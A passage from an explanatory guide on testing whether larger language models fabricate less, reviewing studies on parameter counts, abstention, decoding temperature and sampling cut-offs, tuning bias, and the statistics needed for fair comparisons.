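Choosing between total and active parameters can also change which of two models counts as larger. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B uses all 70 billion. Total parameters are the better default for tests of recall, because Li found that they better predict how many facts a model can produce, but a tester should report both numbers.

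Many commercial models have no published parameter count. *HalluHard* compares GPT-5 with its cheaper versions by product tier, and *KGHaluBench* compares open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters with "larger" proprietary ones whose sizes are not public. The proprietary group includes GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences between the groups may reflect who developed the models as much as their size.

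*Language in vivo vs. in silico*, a study of grammar judgements rather than fabrication, draws a conclusion about parameter count from just three chatbots: Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. It treats Bard as the smallest and takes its near tie with ChatGPT-3.5 as evidence that scaling doesn't always improve performance. But Google trained Bard and OpenAI trained the other two, and better training could easily make up for a smaller size.

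### What each design can show

Comparisons of size fall into four broad designs, listed here from the strongest evidence about size to the weakest:

| Design | What may differ besides size | What a difference in fabrication can show |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained from scratch for an experiment | Very little | The effect of size under those training conditions |
| Open families with documented training | Mostly known differences, such as the amount of text | The effect of size, if the known differences are small |
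| Released families with partly documented training | Training length, distillation, post-training | Whether the larger product fabricates less |
| Leaderboards of many developers' models | Almost everything | How the products compare |

Pythia, an open model family from the research group EleutherAI, is a well-controlled example of the second design because all its models were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens. Few researchers can afford to train large models just for an experiment, so results from the strongest design come from small models and may not carry over to the ones people use.

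### Models trained on known facts

For *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024), Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained models only on facts from Google's knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links a subject to an object, such as an album to one of its tracks. This avoided a problem with ordinary models, where researchers can't tell whether a wrong answer concerns a fact that was missing from the training text, one that the model failed to learn, or one that the text got wrong.

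The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, on 1%, 10% or all of the data. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million entries, and they trained some models on it for 200 passes. To test a model, they gave it a subject and a relation, such as an album and "track", and let it complete the entry. They counted the completion as a fabrication if it matched none of the objects listed in the training data.

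On a fixed dataset, larger models and models trained for longer generally fabricated less, though the rates of two middle-sized models rose at some point on the smallest dataset. Models needed at least 20 passes through the data to get close to their lowest rate, whereas developers at the time usually made one or a few.

Even the largest model, trained the longest on the smallest dataset, fabricated on about 5% of the facts it had seen, or about 1.5% at temperature zero. It had roughly 250 parameters for every fact. According to Hron and colleagues, reaching 5% required a model about ten times larger, and so about ten times the computation, than recommended by Chinchilla, a 2022 rule for dividing computation between model size and training text.

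With model size and the number of passes over the data fixed, a model trained on 10% of the graph fabricated on a larger share of its training facts than one trained on 1%, because it had more facts to store. An ordinary test could give the opposite result, because it uses the same questions for every model and a larger training set will contain more of the answers.

After many passes through the training data, the models also got worse at completing entries they had not seen, some of which they could have inferred from other entries. Every model fabricated on at least half of these unseen entries. If a developer trains its large model for longer than its small one, the extra training could therefore reduce fabrication on familiar facts and increase it on unfamiliar ones, separately from any effect of size.

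The experiment is good evidence that size increases knowledge, but it can't show whether size affects how readily a model answers, because these models never abstained. The models were also tiny by current standards. The data contained no repeated facts, whereas ordinary text repeats common facts, which probably makes them easier to learn.

Hron and colleagues also tested whether a second model, called a detector, could spot the fabrications. They trained separate detectors for each language model. Some detectors read the whole completed entry, and others read the language model's internal state. Detectors were more accurate on the output of larger models, but that figure is misleading because if a model fabricates 5% of the time, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate.

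The paper therefore uses precision, the share of flagged answers that are fabricated, and recall, the share of fabrications that the detector flags. Detectors did worse on larger models when judged by the two measures together, and the paper concludes that larger models' fabrications are harder to detect.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the paper treats its summary measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, as independent of how often the model fabricates. Precision depends heavily on that rate. Suppose a detector catches 80% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. If half of a model's answers are fabrications, 94% of the flagged answers are fabricated. If only 5% are, the figure drops to 46%, although the detector is just as good at telling fabrications from correct answers. Hron and colleagues acknowledge that the differing fabrication rates strongly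 affected their detectors and that they did not adjust for this beyond their choice of measure. A user of a large model would still get more false alarms for each fabrication caught, but the fabrications themselves may be no harder to recognise.

### GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM

The best-known claim that larger models have become less reliable comes from Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023: ten from OpenAI's GPT family, ten from Meta's LLaMA family and twelve from the open BigScience project's BLOOM family. The tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming the largest city within a given distance of another, answering science questions and transforming text or data. They asked each question in 15 wordings and ran the models at temperature zero.

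The researchers sorted about 4.2 million responses into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidance is broader than abstention because it includes irrelevant text and anything else that does not count as an answer. They use the term "ultracrepidarianism" for giving opinions on matters beyond one's knowledge, and measure it as the share of incorrect and avoidant responses that are incorrect. This is the same as the rate when not correct, except that it uses avoidance instead of abstention.

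Larger models were more accurate, but their share of incorrect answers was no lower, and among models without post-training it rose considerably with size. Larger models avoided fewer questions, so incorrect answers made up a larger share of the responses that were not correct. Post-training also led models to avoid far fewer questions and to give more correct and more incorrect answers. The models did not reliably avoid harder questions more often than easier ones.

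In the GPT family, size and post-training changed together. GPT-3 ada, which has 350 million parameters and no post-training, avoided questions far more often than text-davinci-003, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on human feedback. Three other GPT models are the same size as text-davinci-003, so any differences among these four must come from training. GPT-4 almost never avoided a question, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

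The other two families, BLOOM and LLaMA-2, allow a better separation. Their developers released six sizes of BLOOM and three of LLaMA-2 both with and without post-training, and the two versions of each size share the same pretraining. Comparing the two versions of one size holds size constant, and comparing different sizes without post-training removes its influence. Zhou and colleagues used these pairs to separate the two trends, but they ran the post-trained BLOOM models with compressed weights, unlike the other models they ran themselves.

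The study measured scale by the computation used in training, which depends on the amount of text as well as the number of parameters. Meta trained LLaMA-2-7b on twice as much text as the original LLaMA-7b, so it used about twice as much computation with nearly the same number of parameters. Meta also trained the two smaller original LLaMA models on 1 trillion tokens and the two larger ones on 1.4 trillion. The trends therefore describe scaling in general rather than parameter count.

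A model without post-training often fails to answer because it doesn't identify the prompt as a question. A small one may just continue the text. If a larger one identifies questions more often, it will give more wrong answers and avoid fewer questions without being any less cautious. TruthfulQA had much the same problem with small models, whose irrelevant remarks counted as truthful. Post-training also changes how models avoid questions. It replaces some of the irrelevant text with statements that the model doesn't know the answer, which Zhou and colleagues consider an improvement.

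Press coverage tended to leave out these distinctions. SiliconANGLE's *Even as larger AI models improve* (2024) attributed the result to newer, bigger models, and quoted José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, as saying that models "are answering almost everything these days". His observation fits the data, but it reflects training at least as much as size.

Outside experts raised other objections in Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024). Andreas Kaltenbrunner called the study very well done but noted that few people use language models for anagrams or long additions, which are particularly hard for the models. Pablo Haya pointed out that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, more than a year before publishing it. He thought the conclusions probably applied to GPT-4o and Llama 3, but not to OpenAI's o1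 models, which reason before answering. When he tried some of the paper's prompts on o1-preview, it did much better than GPT-4 had.

Zhou and colleagues posted dozens of examples in which o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B still showed the problems, including answering questions beyond their ability instead of declining. They describe the examples as anecdotal, and Haya's trial was also informal. Selected failures can show that a problem persists in newer models, but not whether it has become rarer.

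### Larger models from 2025 and 2026

The gpt-oss models are a more recent and fairly well-matched pair. OpenAI reports their accuracy and overall fabrication rates on SimpleQA and on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The last two columns below are calculated from those figures.

| Test and model | Correct | Fabricated | Abstained | Rate when not correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, 20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% | 98% |
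| SimpleQA, 120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% | 94% |
| PersonQA, 20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% | 63% |
| PersonQA, 120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% | 70% |

The larger model had the lower overall fabrication rate on both tests. On PersonQA, its accuracy was 14 points higher but its fabrication rate was only 4 points lower, because it also abstained less. When it did not answer correctly, it was more likely than the smaller model to fabricate. OpenAI says that smaller models tend to hallucinate more because they have less knowledge of the world, which explains the overall rates but not why the larger model fabricated more often when it did not answer correctly. The company does not state which reasoning setting it used for these tests, and the comparison still does not control for the tenfold difference in training computation.

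KGHaluBench tested the same pair and 23 other models. It asked each model for a short overview of a person, work or other entity drawn from Wikidata, a public database, and checked whether the response matched a description of that entity. The table below gives the results. From the third model onward, all figures except abstentions are calculated from published rates.

| Model | Matched | Fabricated | Abstained | Rate when not matched |
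|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 55.4% | 6.8% | 37.9% | 15% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 22.2% | 21.8% | 55.9% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 47.2% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.5% | 3.9% | 49.7% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 82.6% | 7.4% | 10.1% | 42% |

Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are the most useful pair to compare, because they are nearly the same size and matched the description equally often. Gemma fabricated on 58.67% of the entities and Llama on 30.00%. That gap of almost 29 points is larger than the gap of about 23 points between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, which has 50 times as many parameters.

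Equal matching doesn't prove equal knowledge, since Llama may have recognised some of the entities on which it abstained. The automatic check also agreed with human judgement only 79% of the time. If it made more mistakes on one model's style of writing, the true gap could be larger or smaller. Such errors are unlikely to account for most of the gap, because nearly all of it corresponds to the difference in abstention rates, which were 31% for Llama and less than 3% for Gemma.

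Within Llama 3.1, the larger model fabricated less by both measures. Zhou and colleagues found the opposite trend in older models for the rate when not correct. Among OpenAI's commercial models, the difference between the flagship and its cheaper version changed direction from one generation to the next. GPT-5 matched far more descriptions than GPT-5-mini but fabricated on almost twice as many entities. In the previous generation, GPT-4.1 fabricated on about 11% of entities and GPT-4.1-mini on about 22%, and both abstained on less than 1%.

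The gpt-oss results also vary with the test. The smaller model abstained on 56% of KGHaluBench's entities but only 2% of SimpleQA's questions. It may abstain more readily when it doesn't recognize a subject than when it lacks a detail about one. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often it abstains in general.

### Same size, different training

Several other tests show large differences between models of equal size. *Know2Guess* (2026) includes a set of questions that a model should decline. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B declined all of them, and Meta's Llama-3-8B declined 11%. However, Qwen3-8B also declined 36% of the questions it should have answered.

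Jung and Gonen used nonexistent medical terms to compare general models with versions that had further training in medicine. The further training lowered fabrication from 90% in Google's Gemma 3 4B to 47% in its medical version, MedGemma 4B, but raised it from 67% in Mistral 7B to 76% in BioMistral 7B. The number of parameters was the same within each pair.

Comparing models within a family reduces these differences, and larger models in a family often do better. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about their physical surroundings. Larger models abstained more appropriately within the Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL families, but size did not consistently improve abstention across model designs. *UniKnow* (2025) found that when the prompt told models to abstain where appropriate, a reliability score that accounts for abstention rose clearly with size,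 while accuracy stayed about the same for most models.

Other families do not follow this pattern. Size hardly affected average abstention in the Llama 3.1 models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested. Jung and Gonen found that fabrication jumped at the largest size in both Qwen 3 and Llama 3, in some cases to above the smallest model's rate. Size itself or an unnoticed difference in training could explain such a jump, and the released models alone are not enough to determine which.

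### A procedure for comparing sizes

A tester who can't train models from scratch can still remove the most obvious differences:

1. Choose at least two families with published parameter counts, and at least three sizes from the same release of each. Two sizes would have missed the reversal in Qwen 3. Mixing releases is risky even under one brand name. On KGHaluBench, Llama 3.3 70B abstained on only 6% of entities, far less than either Llama 3.1 model, so it would be a poor choice for the middle of the Llama 3.1 line.

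2. Record what the developer has disclosed about each model's training text, training length, distillation and post-training. If one size differs from the others in a way that could affect abstention, report the results with and without it.

3. Give every model the same prompt, tools and reasoning setting. Where there are several reasoning settings, test every size at each of them. The same label may produce longer reasoning in one model than in another, so record the length as well.

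4. If the developer has released versions with and without post-training, test both at every size. Suppose fabrication rises from 40% to 50% with size before post-training and falls from 60% to 45% after it. The effect of size then depends on post-training, and neither trend alone would describe the family.

5. Report accuracy, fabrication and abstention for each family separately, and work out the change with size inside each one before combining anything. If fabrication falls with size in every family, that is much better evidence than a line through all the models. If it falls in some and rises in others, an average mostly reflects which families the tester happened to include.

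## Choosing the decoding settings

Even if two models differ only in size, the gap between their fabrication rates depends on how the tester turns their probabilities into text. Before each token, a model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the token's probability at temperature *T* is

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*),

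with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. Temperature 1 gives the model's unadjusted probabilities. Dividing by a small *T* stretches the differences between scores, which is why temperatures near zero behave like greedy decoding, and dividing by a large one shrinks them. To convert from temperature 1 to another temperature, raise each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results to add up to 100%. At temperature 0.5, that means squaring them.

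Some testers read token probabilities directly. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), the software that runs models typically reports probabilities at temperature 1, whatever temperature it used to pick the token. A tester who wants the probabilities used to pick the token has to calculate them with the temperature formula.

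Testers can also apply a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens before the draw, whereas temperature keeps every token and leaves the ranking unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%, and draws one. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, does the same with the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced nucleus sampling because always choosing the most likely text led to bland or endlessly repeating passages, while the many tokens with very low probabilities were unreliable. A later method, min-p sampling, drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's.

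Suppose a model gives five possible years probabilities of 40%, 25%, 15%, 11% and 9%. The methods keep different numbers of them at temperature 1:

| Cut-off | Years kept | Wrong if the top year is correct | Wrong if the fourth year is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 60% | 89% |
| Top-k, *k* = 2 | 2 | 38% | 100% |
| Min-p, 0.3 | 3 | 50% | 100% |
| Nucleus, *p* = 0.9 | 4 | 56% | 88% |

A cut-off makes the model more accurate if the correct answer ranks high, but excludes that answer if it ranks too low. The same setting can also affect two models differently. If a less certain model gives each of ten possible years a probability of 10%, nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 keeps nine of them, while top-k with *k* = 2 still keeps two.

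### One question with three possible answers

Suppose two models never abstain and choose among three single-token answers to a question:

| Answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45% | 35% |
| Wrong answer 1 | 35% | 45% |
| Wrong answer 2 | 20% | 20% |

At temperature 0.5, squaring model A's probabilities gives 0.2025, 0.1225 and 0.04, which add up to 0.365. The correct answer's new probability is 0.2025/0.365, or about 55%. The same calculation for model B gives about 34%.

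| Decoding | Model A wrong | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 55% | 65% |
| Temperature 0.5 | about 45% | about 66% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

The models differ by only 10 points at temperature 1, but greedy decoding makes one look perfect and the other hopeless.

Greedy decoding can also hide a real difference. Suppose model C gives the correct answer a probability of 80%, while model D gives it 40% and no wrong answer more than 35%. At temperature 1, C is wrong 20% of the time and D 60%, but under greedy decoding both are always right.

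When a model's most probable answer is wrong, a low temperature can make it repeat the error. *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs* (2025) had ChatGPT attempt the same programming tasks ten times at several temperatures. It failed some tasks, including fairly simple ones, every time at low temperatures but sometimes solved them at higher temperatures. The overall share of plausible answers hardly changed with temperature.

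Asking more questions doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose a large model has A's probabilities on 60 of 100 questions and B's on the other 40, and a small model has A's on 40 and B's on 60. At temperature 1, the large model is wrong 59% of the time and the small one 61%. Under greedy decoding, the rates are 40% and 60%. Both results are correct, but greedy decoding measures how often the most probable answer is wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 measures the total probability of all the wrong answers.

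If models may abstain, lowering the temperature can reduce fabrication in one model and increase it in another, depending on how widely their wrong answers are spread. Suppose a model gives "I don't know" a probability of 30% and seven wrong names 10% each. It fabricates 70% of the time at temperature 1, 44% at temperature 0.5 and never under greedy decoding. If it instead gives one wrong name 60% and another 10%, it still fabricates 70% of the time at temperature 1, but 80% at temperature 0.5 and always under greedy decoding.

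Real answers usually take several tokens, and greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer because it picks one token at a time. Suppose a model writes a year in two tokens. It gives "18" a probability of 55% and "19" a probability of 45%, and always follows "19" with "25". If the most probable ending after "18" has a 20% chance, greedy decoding produces an answer with an overall probability of 11% and misses 1925, which has 45%. The squaring rule therefore doesn't apply to answers of more than one token.

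### Studies in which decoding changed the result

Model size and decoding both had large effects in an early experiment with models trained on the same text. In *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022) had five models continue short prompts. They calculated the share of names, such as those of people and places, in the continuations that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The table gives this error rate for prompts that were true statements, and the rate at which the greedy continuations ended in repetition.

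| Parameters | Error, nucleus (*p* = 0.9) | Error, greedy | Repetition, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126M | 63.7% | 48.6% | 59.1% |
| 357M | 56.7% | 43.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.3B | 52.4% | 39.9% | 33.1% |
| 8.3B | 40.6% | 28.1% | 19.4% |
| 530B | 33.3% | 20.9% | 15.9% |

Larger models made fewer errors with either method. From the smallest model to the largest, the error rate fell by about 30 points with nucleus sampling and 28 with greedy decoding. The result would have been different if the models had not all used the same method, because the 8.3-billion-parameter model with greedy decoding had a lower error rate than a model 64 times its size with nucleus sampling.

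Lee and colleagues attribute nucleus sampling's errors to its adding the same amount of randomness at every step, which can lead the model to mix up names or invent details. But greedy decoding's advantage may be partly artificial, because text that repeats one sentence has few chances to introduce a wrong name. The smallest models repeated themselves most. The measure also counts a true name as an error if the Wikipedia article doesn't mention it.

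Invented software packages are another well-studied case, partly because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) varied the temperature for four models writing Python code. For the OpenAI models, the rate of invented packages rose slightly between temperatures 0 and 1 and sharply between 1 and 2, reaching 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and 8.9% for GPT-4. The open models, at the highest temperatures they allowed, recommended more invented packages than real ones.

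Spracklen and colleagues expected cut-offs to help by removing unlikely tokens, but the top-p, top-k and min-p settings they tried raised the rate of invented packages by 1.16% on average. Their repetition test suggests why. They reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, ten times each. The same invented name came back in all ten runs for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. A cut-off can remove names that come from an unlucky draw, but it makes a name that is already the most probable even more likely, so the two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

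Other studies don't show fabrication rising with temperature. Zheng, Guan and Liu (2026), in *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates*, found that temperature had no significant effect on invented Rust packages. In *Grounded Optimization* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano rewrote personal documents, and detected errors fell from 62 at temperature 0 to 45 at temperature 1. The paper advises caution because the counts varied so much between documents, and it classed only one of the 45 errors as a fabrication.

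More recent work on packages shows the effect of size itself changing with the decoding method. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, asked eight small models to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 1 from the 50 most probable tokens. The table shows the share of recommended packages that did not exist for two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5:

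| Language | 1.5B, sampled | 3B, sampled | 1.5B, greedy | 3B, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35.1% | 21.2% | 14.9% | 15.3% |
| JavaScript | 40.4% | 26.2% | 18.0% | 21.1% |
| Ruby | 49.0% | 24.2% | 28.5% | 18.8% |
| Rust | 63.1% | 33.7% | 31.7% | 19.9% |

The larger model did better than the smaller one in every language with sampling, by 14 to 29 points, but slightly worse in Python and JavaScript with greedy decoding.

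Long lists explain part of the gap under sampling. The smaller model recommended 100,896 packages and the larger one 30,201, and models tended to invent a higher share of packages on prompts that produced long lists. Djire and colleagues also averaged the rates for each prompt, so that a long list counted no more than a short one. By this measure, the gap in Python shrank from 14 points to less than one, and in JavaScript the smaller model had a slightly lower rate than the larger one, at 23.8% against 25.4%. The choice of decoding method can therefore affect how much a model writes as well as how often each claim is false.

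The study's average fabrication rate fell from 29.7% with sampling to 25.6% with greedy decoding. But greedy decoding raised the rate for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder in all four languages, including from 49.1% to 70.7% in Rust. For the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.1 8B, the published rates for the two methods are identical in every language. That is very unlikely when one method draws at random, so those figures may contain a mistake. They also make the average result less reliable.

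The effects of more elaborate decoding methods vary even more between models. DoLa compares the predictions of an early and a late layer of the model and favours tokens that are more probable in the late layer. With the settings Djire and colleagues used, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B invented 87.3% of its Python packages, but Mistral 7B invented only 10.1%. *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation* (2025) proposed applying this comparison only at selected tokens, and reported lower rates than greedy decoding across nine models. Djire and colleagues found the reverse in Python, where this method averaged 27.6% and greedy decoding 19.3%. The difference may come from the models or the settings, since Djire and colleagues used one configuration for every model.

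### Three policies for setting the decoder

A tester can give every model the same setting, leave each at its developer's default, or look for the best setting for each. These policies answer different questions:

| Policy | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Same setting for all models | Which model fabricates more under this particular procedure? |
| Developer's default | Which model fabricates more for a user who changes nothing? |
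| Best setting for each model | Which model fabricates more after someone has tuned it? |

Using the same setting for every model is the natural choice for studying size, because it removes an obvious difference between the models. Djire and colleagues argue that a method that does well under shared settings is less likely to owe its success to tuning, though they accept that some models will do slightly worse than they could. However, a shared setting can still favour one size, as greedy decoding and sampling did with Qwen 2.5. It is safer to test every size at two or more shared settings, including greedy decoding and temperature 1. If the larger model does better at all of them, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the choice of setting matters little. If the order changes, neither result should be generalised.

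Some developers' interfaces restrict the decoding settings, so a tester can't always use the same ones for every model. Fan and colleagues could not change the temperature of OpenAI's GPT models for HalluHard, and they quote Google's advice to keep Gemini 3 at temperature 1 because a lower one may cause looping or worse performance. Spracklen and colleagues could not set top-k or min-p through OpenAI's interface. A tester who compares one of these models with an open one can sometimes give the open model the same fixed setting, but only if the developer has disclosed what it is.

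Default settings avoid this problem and show how the products behave as supplied. Zheng and colleagues used the defaults for their main comparison of six models. But if a developer gives its small model a higher default temperature than its large one, part of the difference between the models will come from the temperature. Defaults can also change after a test, so the tester should record the date and whatever settings are visible.

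Tuning the decoding settings separately for each model suits a company that will also tune its chosen model before using it. The tester has to decide what counts as the best setting, because the temperature that gives the highest accuracy may not give the lowest fabrication rate. The tester also needs to put comparable effort into tuning each model.

### The 172-billion-token study

The largest test of temperature and fabrication is Roig's March 2026 study of how models answer questions about documents. It covered 35 open-weight models with 1 to 480 billion parameters. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1) for every combination of document length and hardware tested. A program generated the documents from a database of made-up facts, so the correct answers were known and no language model had to grade the responses. The fabrication rate covers questions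 about absent entities and questions about details missing from particular documents.

The table shows the results for Llama 3.1. The first column of rates uses the temperature at which each model was most accurate overall, and the other two use each model's lowest fabrication rate at any temperature or on any hardware.

| Model | 32,000 tokens, most accurate setting | 32,000 tokens, lowest rate | 128,000 tokens, lowest rate |
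|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 39.98% | 32.15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.04% | 49.50% | 56.67% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 26.51% | 26.51% | 30.62% |

The middle model did worst in every column. Roig describes the largest and smallest models as fabricating at similar rates. That is fair for the longer documents, but with the shorter ones the largest fabricated a third less often than the smallest.

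Size seemed to help more among the smaller Qwen3 models. With the shorter documents, the lowest fabrication rate fell from 57% at 4 billion parameters to 27% at 8 billion and 21% at both 14 billion and 32 billion. However, a later release of the 4-billion-parameter model fabricated only 25% of the time, slightly less than the original 8-billion-parameter model. Training also seems the most likely reason that Llama 3.1 70B and Z.ai's GLM 4.5 Air fabricated at different rates. They were almost equally good at finding facts in a single document, but GLM 4.5 Air's lowest fabrication rate was 3.4%. Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its resistance to fabrication better than its size does.

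#### Answers that never end

Temperature had a much clearer effect on another failure. Some models began repeating themselves and continued until they reached the maximum length, most often at temperature zero:

| Model and document length | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
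| Llama 3.2 3B, 32,000 tokens | 3.23% | 1.65% | 1.18% | 0.20% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

Once repetition becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding continues to repeat, whereas random sampling may break the loop. With the shorter documents, this problem was noticeable in only a few of the smaller models. Comparing model sizes at temperature zero can therefore penalise small models for a failure that has little to do with inventing facts.

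Such failures may also affect the measured fabrication rate, which Roig defines as the error rate on questions about missing information. If endless answers count as errors and are about as common on these questions as on others, Llama 3.1 8B's rate with 128,000 tokens could fall by about 12 points between temperatures 0 and 1 even if the model fabricated just as often. A tester should count endless answers separately.

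#### Do higher temperatures reduce fabrication?

Roig concludes from 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models. The fabrication rate was lowest at temperature zero in 42 combinations and at one of the three higher temperatures in the other 48.

That count compares temperature zero with three higher temperatures combined. If all four settings were equivalent and equally noisy, temperature zero would win about a quarter of the time, in 22 or 23 cases, but it won almost twice as many. If the higher temperatures split the other 48 wins equally, each would have 16. One of them would have needed at least 43 of the 48 to beat temperature zero's total. The count is therefore poor support for raising the temperature to reduce fabrication.

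It doesn't establish that temperature zero is best either, for several reasons:

- Ties may have affected the count. DeepSeek V3.1 had a rate of exactly 14.38% at three temperatures on one type of hardware, and because the two totals add up to 90, every tie for the lowest rate must have gone to one side or the other.
- The same model appears several times, with different document lengths and hardware. If temperature zero suits a model, it may win in all of that model's combinations, so the 90 results are not independent.
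- The rates are not equally noisy. At temperature zero, eight runs give nearly the same answers, so averaging them removes little of the luck in which answer comes out on top for each question. At higher temperatures, averaging removes more of it. A noisier setting is more likely to come out both best and worst, and if the three other rates were almost identical, temperature zero would win about half the time by chance.
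- Temperature zero is at one end of the range. If fabrication rose steadily with temperature in half the models and fell steadily in the other half, temperature zero would again win half the time.

Temperature zero's actual share was 47%. This is consistent with small effects in both directions, which would be expected if wrong answers are concentrated in some models and spread out in others. A better test would report the average change in fabrication from temperature zero to each other setting, with an error margin that treats repeated results from the same model as related.

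Differences between machines give some idea of the noise in fabrication rates. At temperature zero, the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters fabricated 24.0% of the time on one NVIDIA server and 21.6% on another of the same type. The difference was much larger for DeepSeek V3.1 at that temperature, with 14.38% on AMD hardware and 6.35% on NVIDIA's. Roig suspects that the machines ran different versions of the software that serves the model. Testers should therefore record the software version along with the temperature, and ideally use the same version for every model.

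The study is a preprint by a single researcher at the company Kamiwaza AI, and nobody has replicated its findings with a different method. Generative AI drafted most of the text and produced the tables, which people then reviewed. Some figures are inconsistent; for example, GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate at its most accurate setting is 5.75% in one table and 3.37% in another. The Llama 3.1 figures agree wherever they appear, and the gaps between those models with the shorter documents are much larger than this discrepancy.

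### Why the lowest rate is too low

Reporting each model's lowest rate makes fabrication look rarer than it is, because the lowest of several measurements is likely to be one in which random error lowered the rate. Suppose a model's true rate is 30% at all four temperatures, and each measured rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of the four measurements will average about 27.9%. With eight settings, it will average about 27.2%.

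The bias can also make models with the same true rate look different. If a second model also has a true rate of 30% but its measurements are twice as noisy, its lowest rate over four temperatures will average about 25.9%, 2 points below the first model's. A model tested on more hardware platforms also has an advantage, because it has more chances of a low result. The bias could easily change the order of models whose rates differ by a point or two, but it is unlikely to explain the order of the Llama 3.1 models with the shorter documents, where the gaps are about 10 and 23 points.

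A dispute over min-p sampling shows how unequal tuning can affect a comparison. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined a prominent paper's claim that min-p produces better and more varied text than older methods. In the original creative-writing test, min-p received about twice as much tuning as top-p and about ten times as much as sampling with temperature alone.

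Schaeffer and colleagues tested the methods again on a set of maths problems, using models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. They tried 31 temperatures, combined with six cut-off values each for top-k, top-p and min-p. They then drew equal numbers of settings at random for each method, from 1 to 100, and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other methods. When they repeated the test with a different prompt format, min-p scored higher for only 2 of 12 models.

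Those tests measured accuracy and writing quality, but the same problem applies to fabrication. If a developer tries ten settings on its flagship model and two on its small one, the flagship gets more chances at a low fabrication rate, whether by luck or because a setting suits it.

To compare tuned models fairly, a tester can try the same settings on each model, choose each model's best setting using half the questions, and report its rate on the other half. The halves should not share closely related questions, because luck on one half could then carry over to the other. In the example with a true rate of 30%, the chosen setting would still look too good on the first half but would average 30% on the second.

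## How many questions and samples the comparison needs

Suppose a tester finds that a large model fabricates 5 points less often than a small one. Repeating the test could give a different gap even if neither model has changed, because chance affects the result in several ways:

| Source of chance variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Which questions the tester happened to use | More questions |
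| Which answers the models happened to give | More samples per question, or more questions |
| The wording of the prompt | More wordings |
| The grader | More graders, or checks by people |
| The software that runs the model | Repeated runs, ideally on different set-ups |

Asking each question ten times in the same session mostly helps with the second source alone.

The standard error of a result is the typical size of its chance variation. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the 95% margin. If a tester repeated the whole procedure many times, the range of the result plus or minus this margin would include the true value about 95% of the time. This holds only for the sources of variation that the standard error includes, and published standard errors often leave out the last three.

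### Comparing the models question by question

Suppose both models answer the same 400 questions once. The small model fabricates on 120 and the large one on 100, and 80 of these questions are the same:

| | Large model fabricates | Large model does not |
|---|---|---|
| Small model fabricates | 80 | 40 |
| Small model does not | 20 | 260 |

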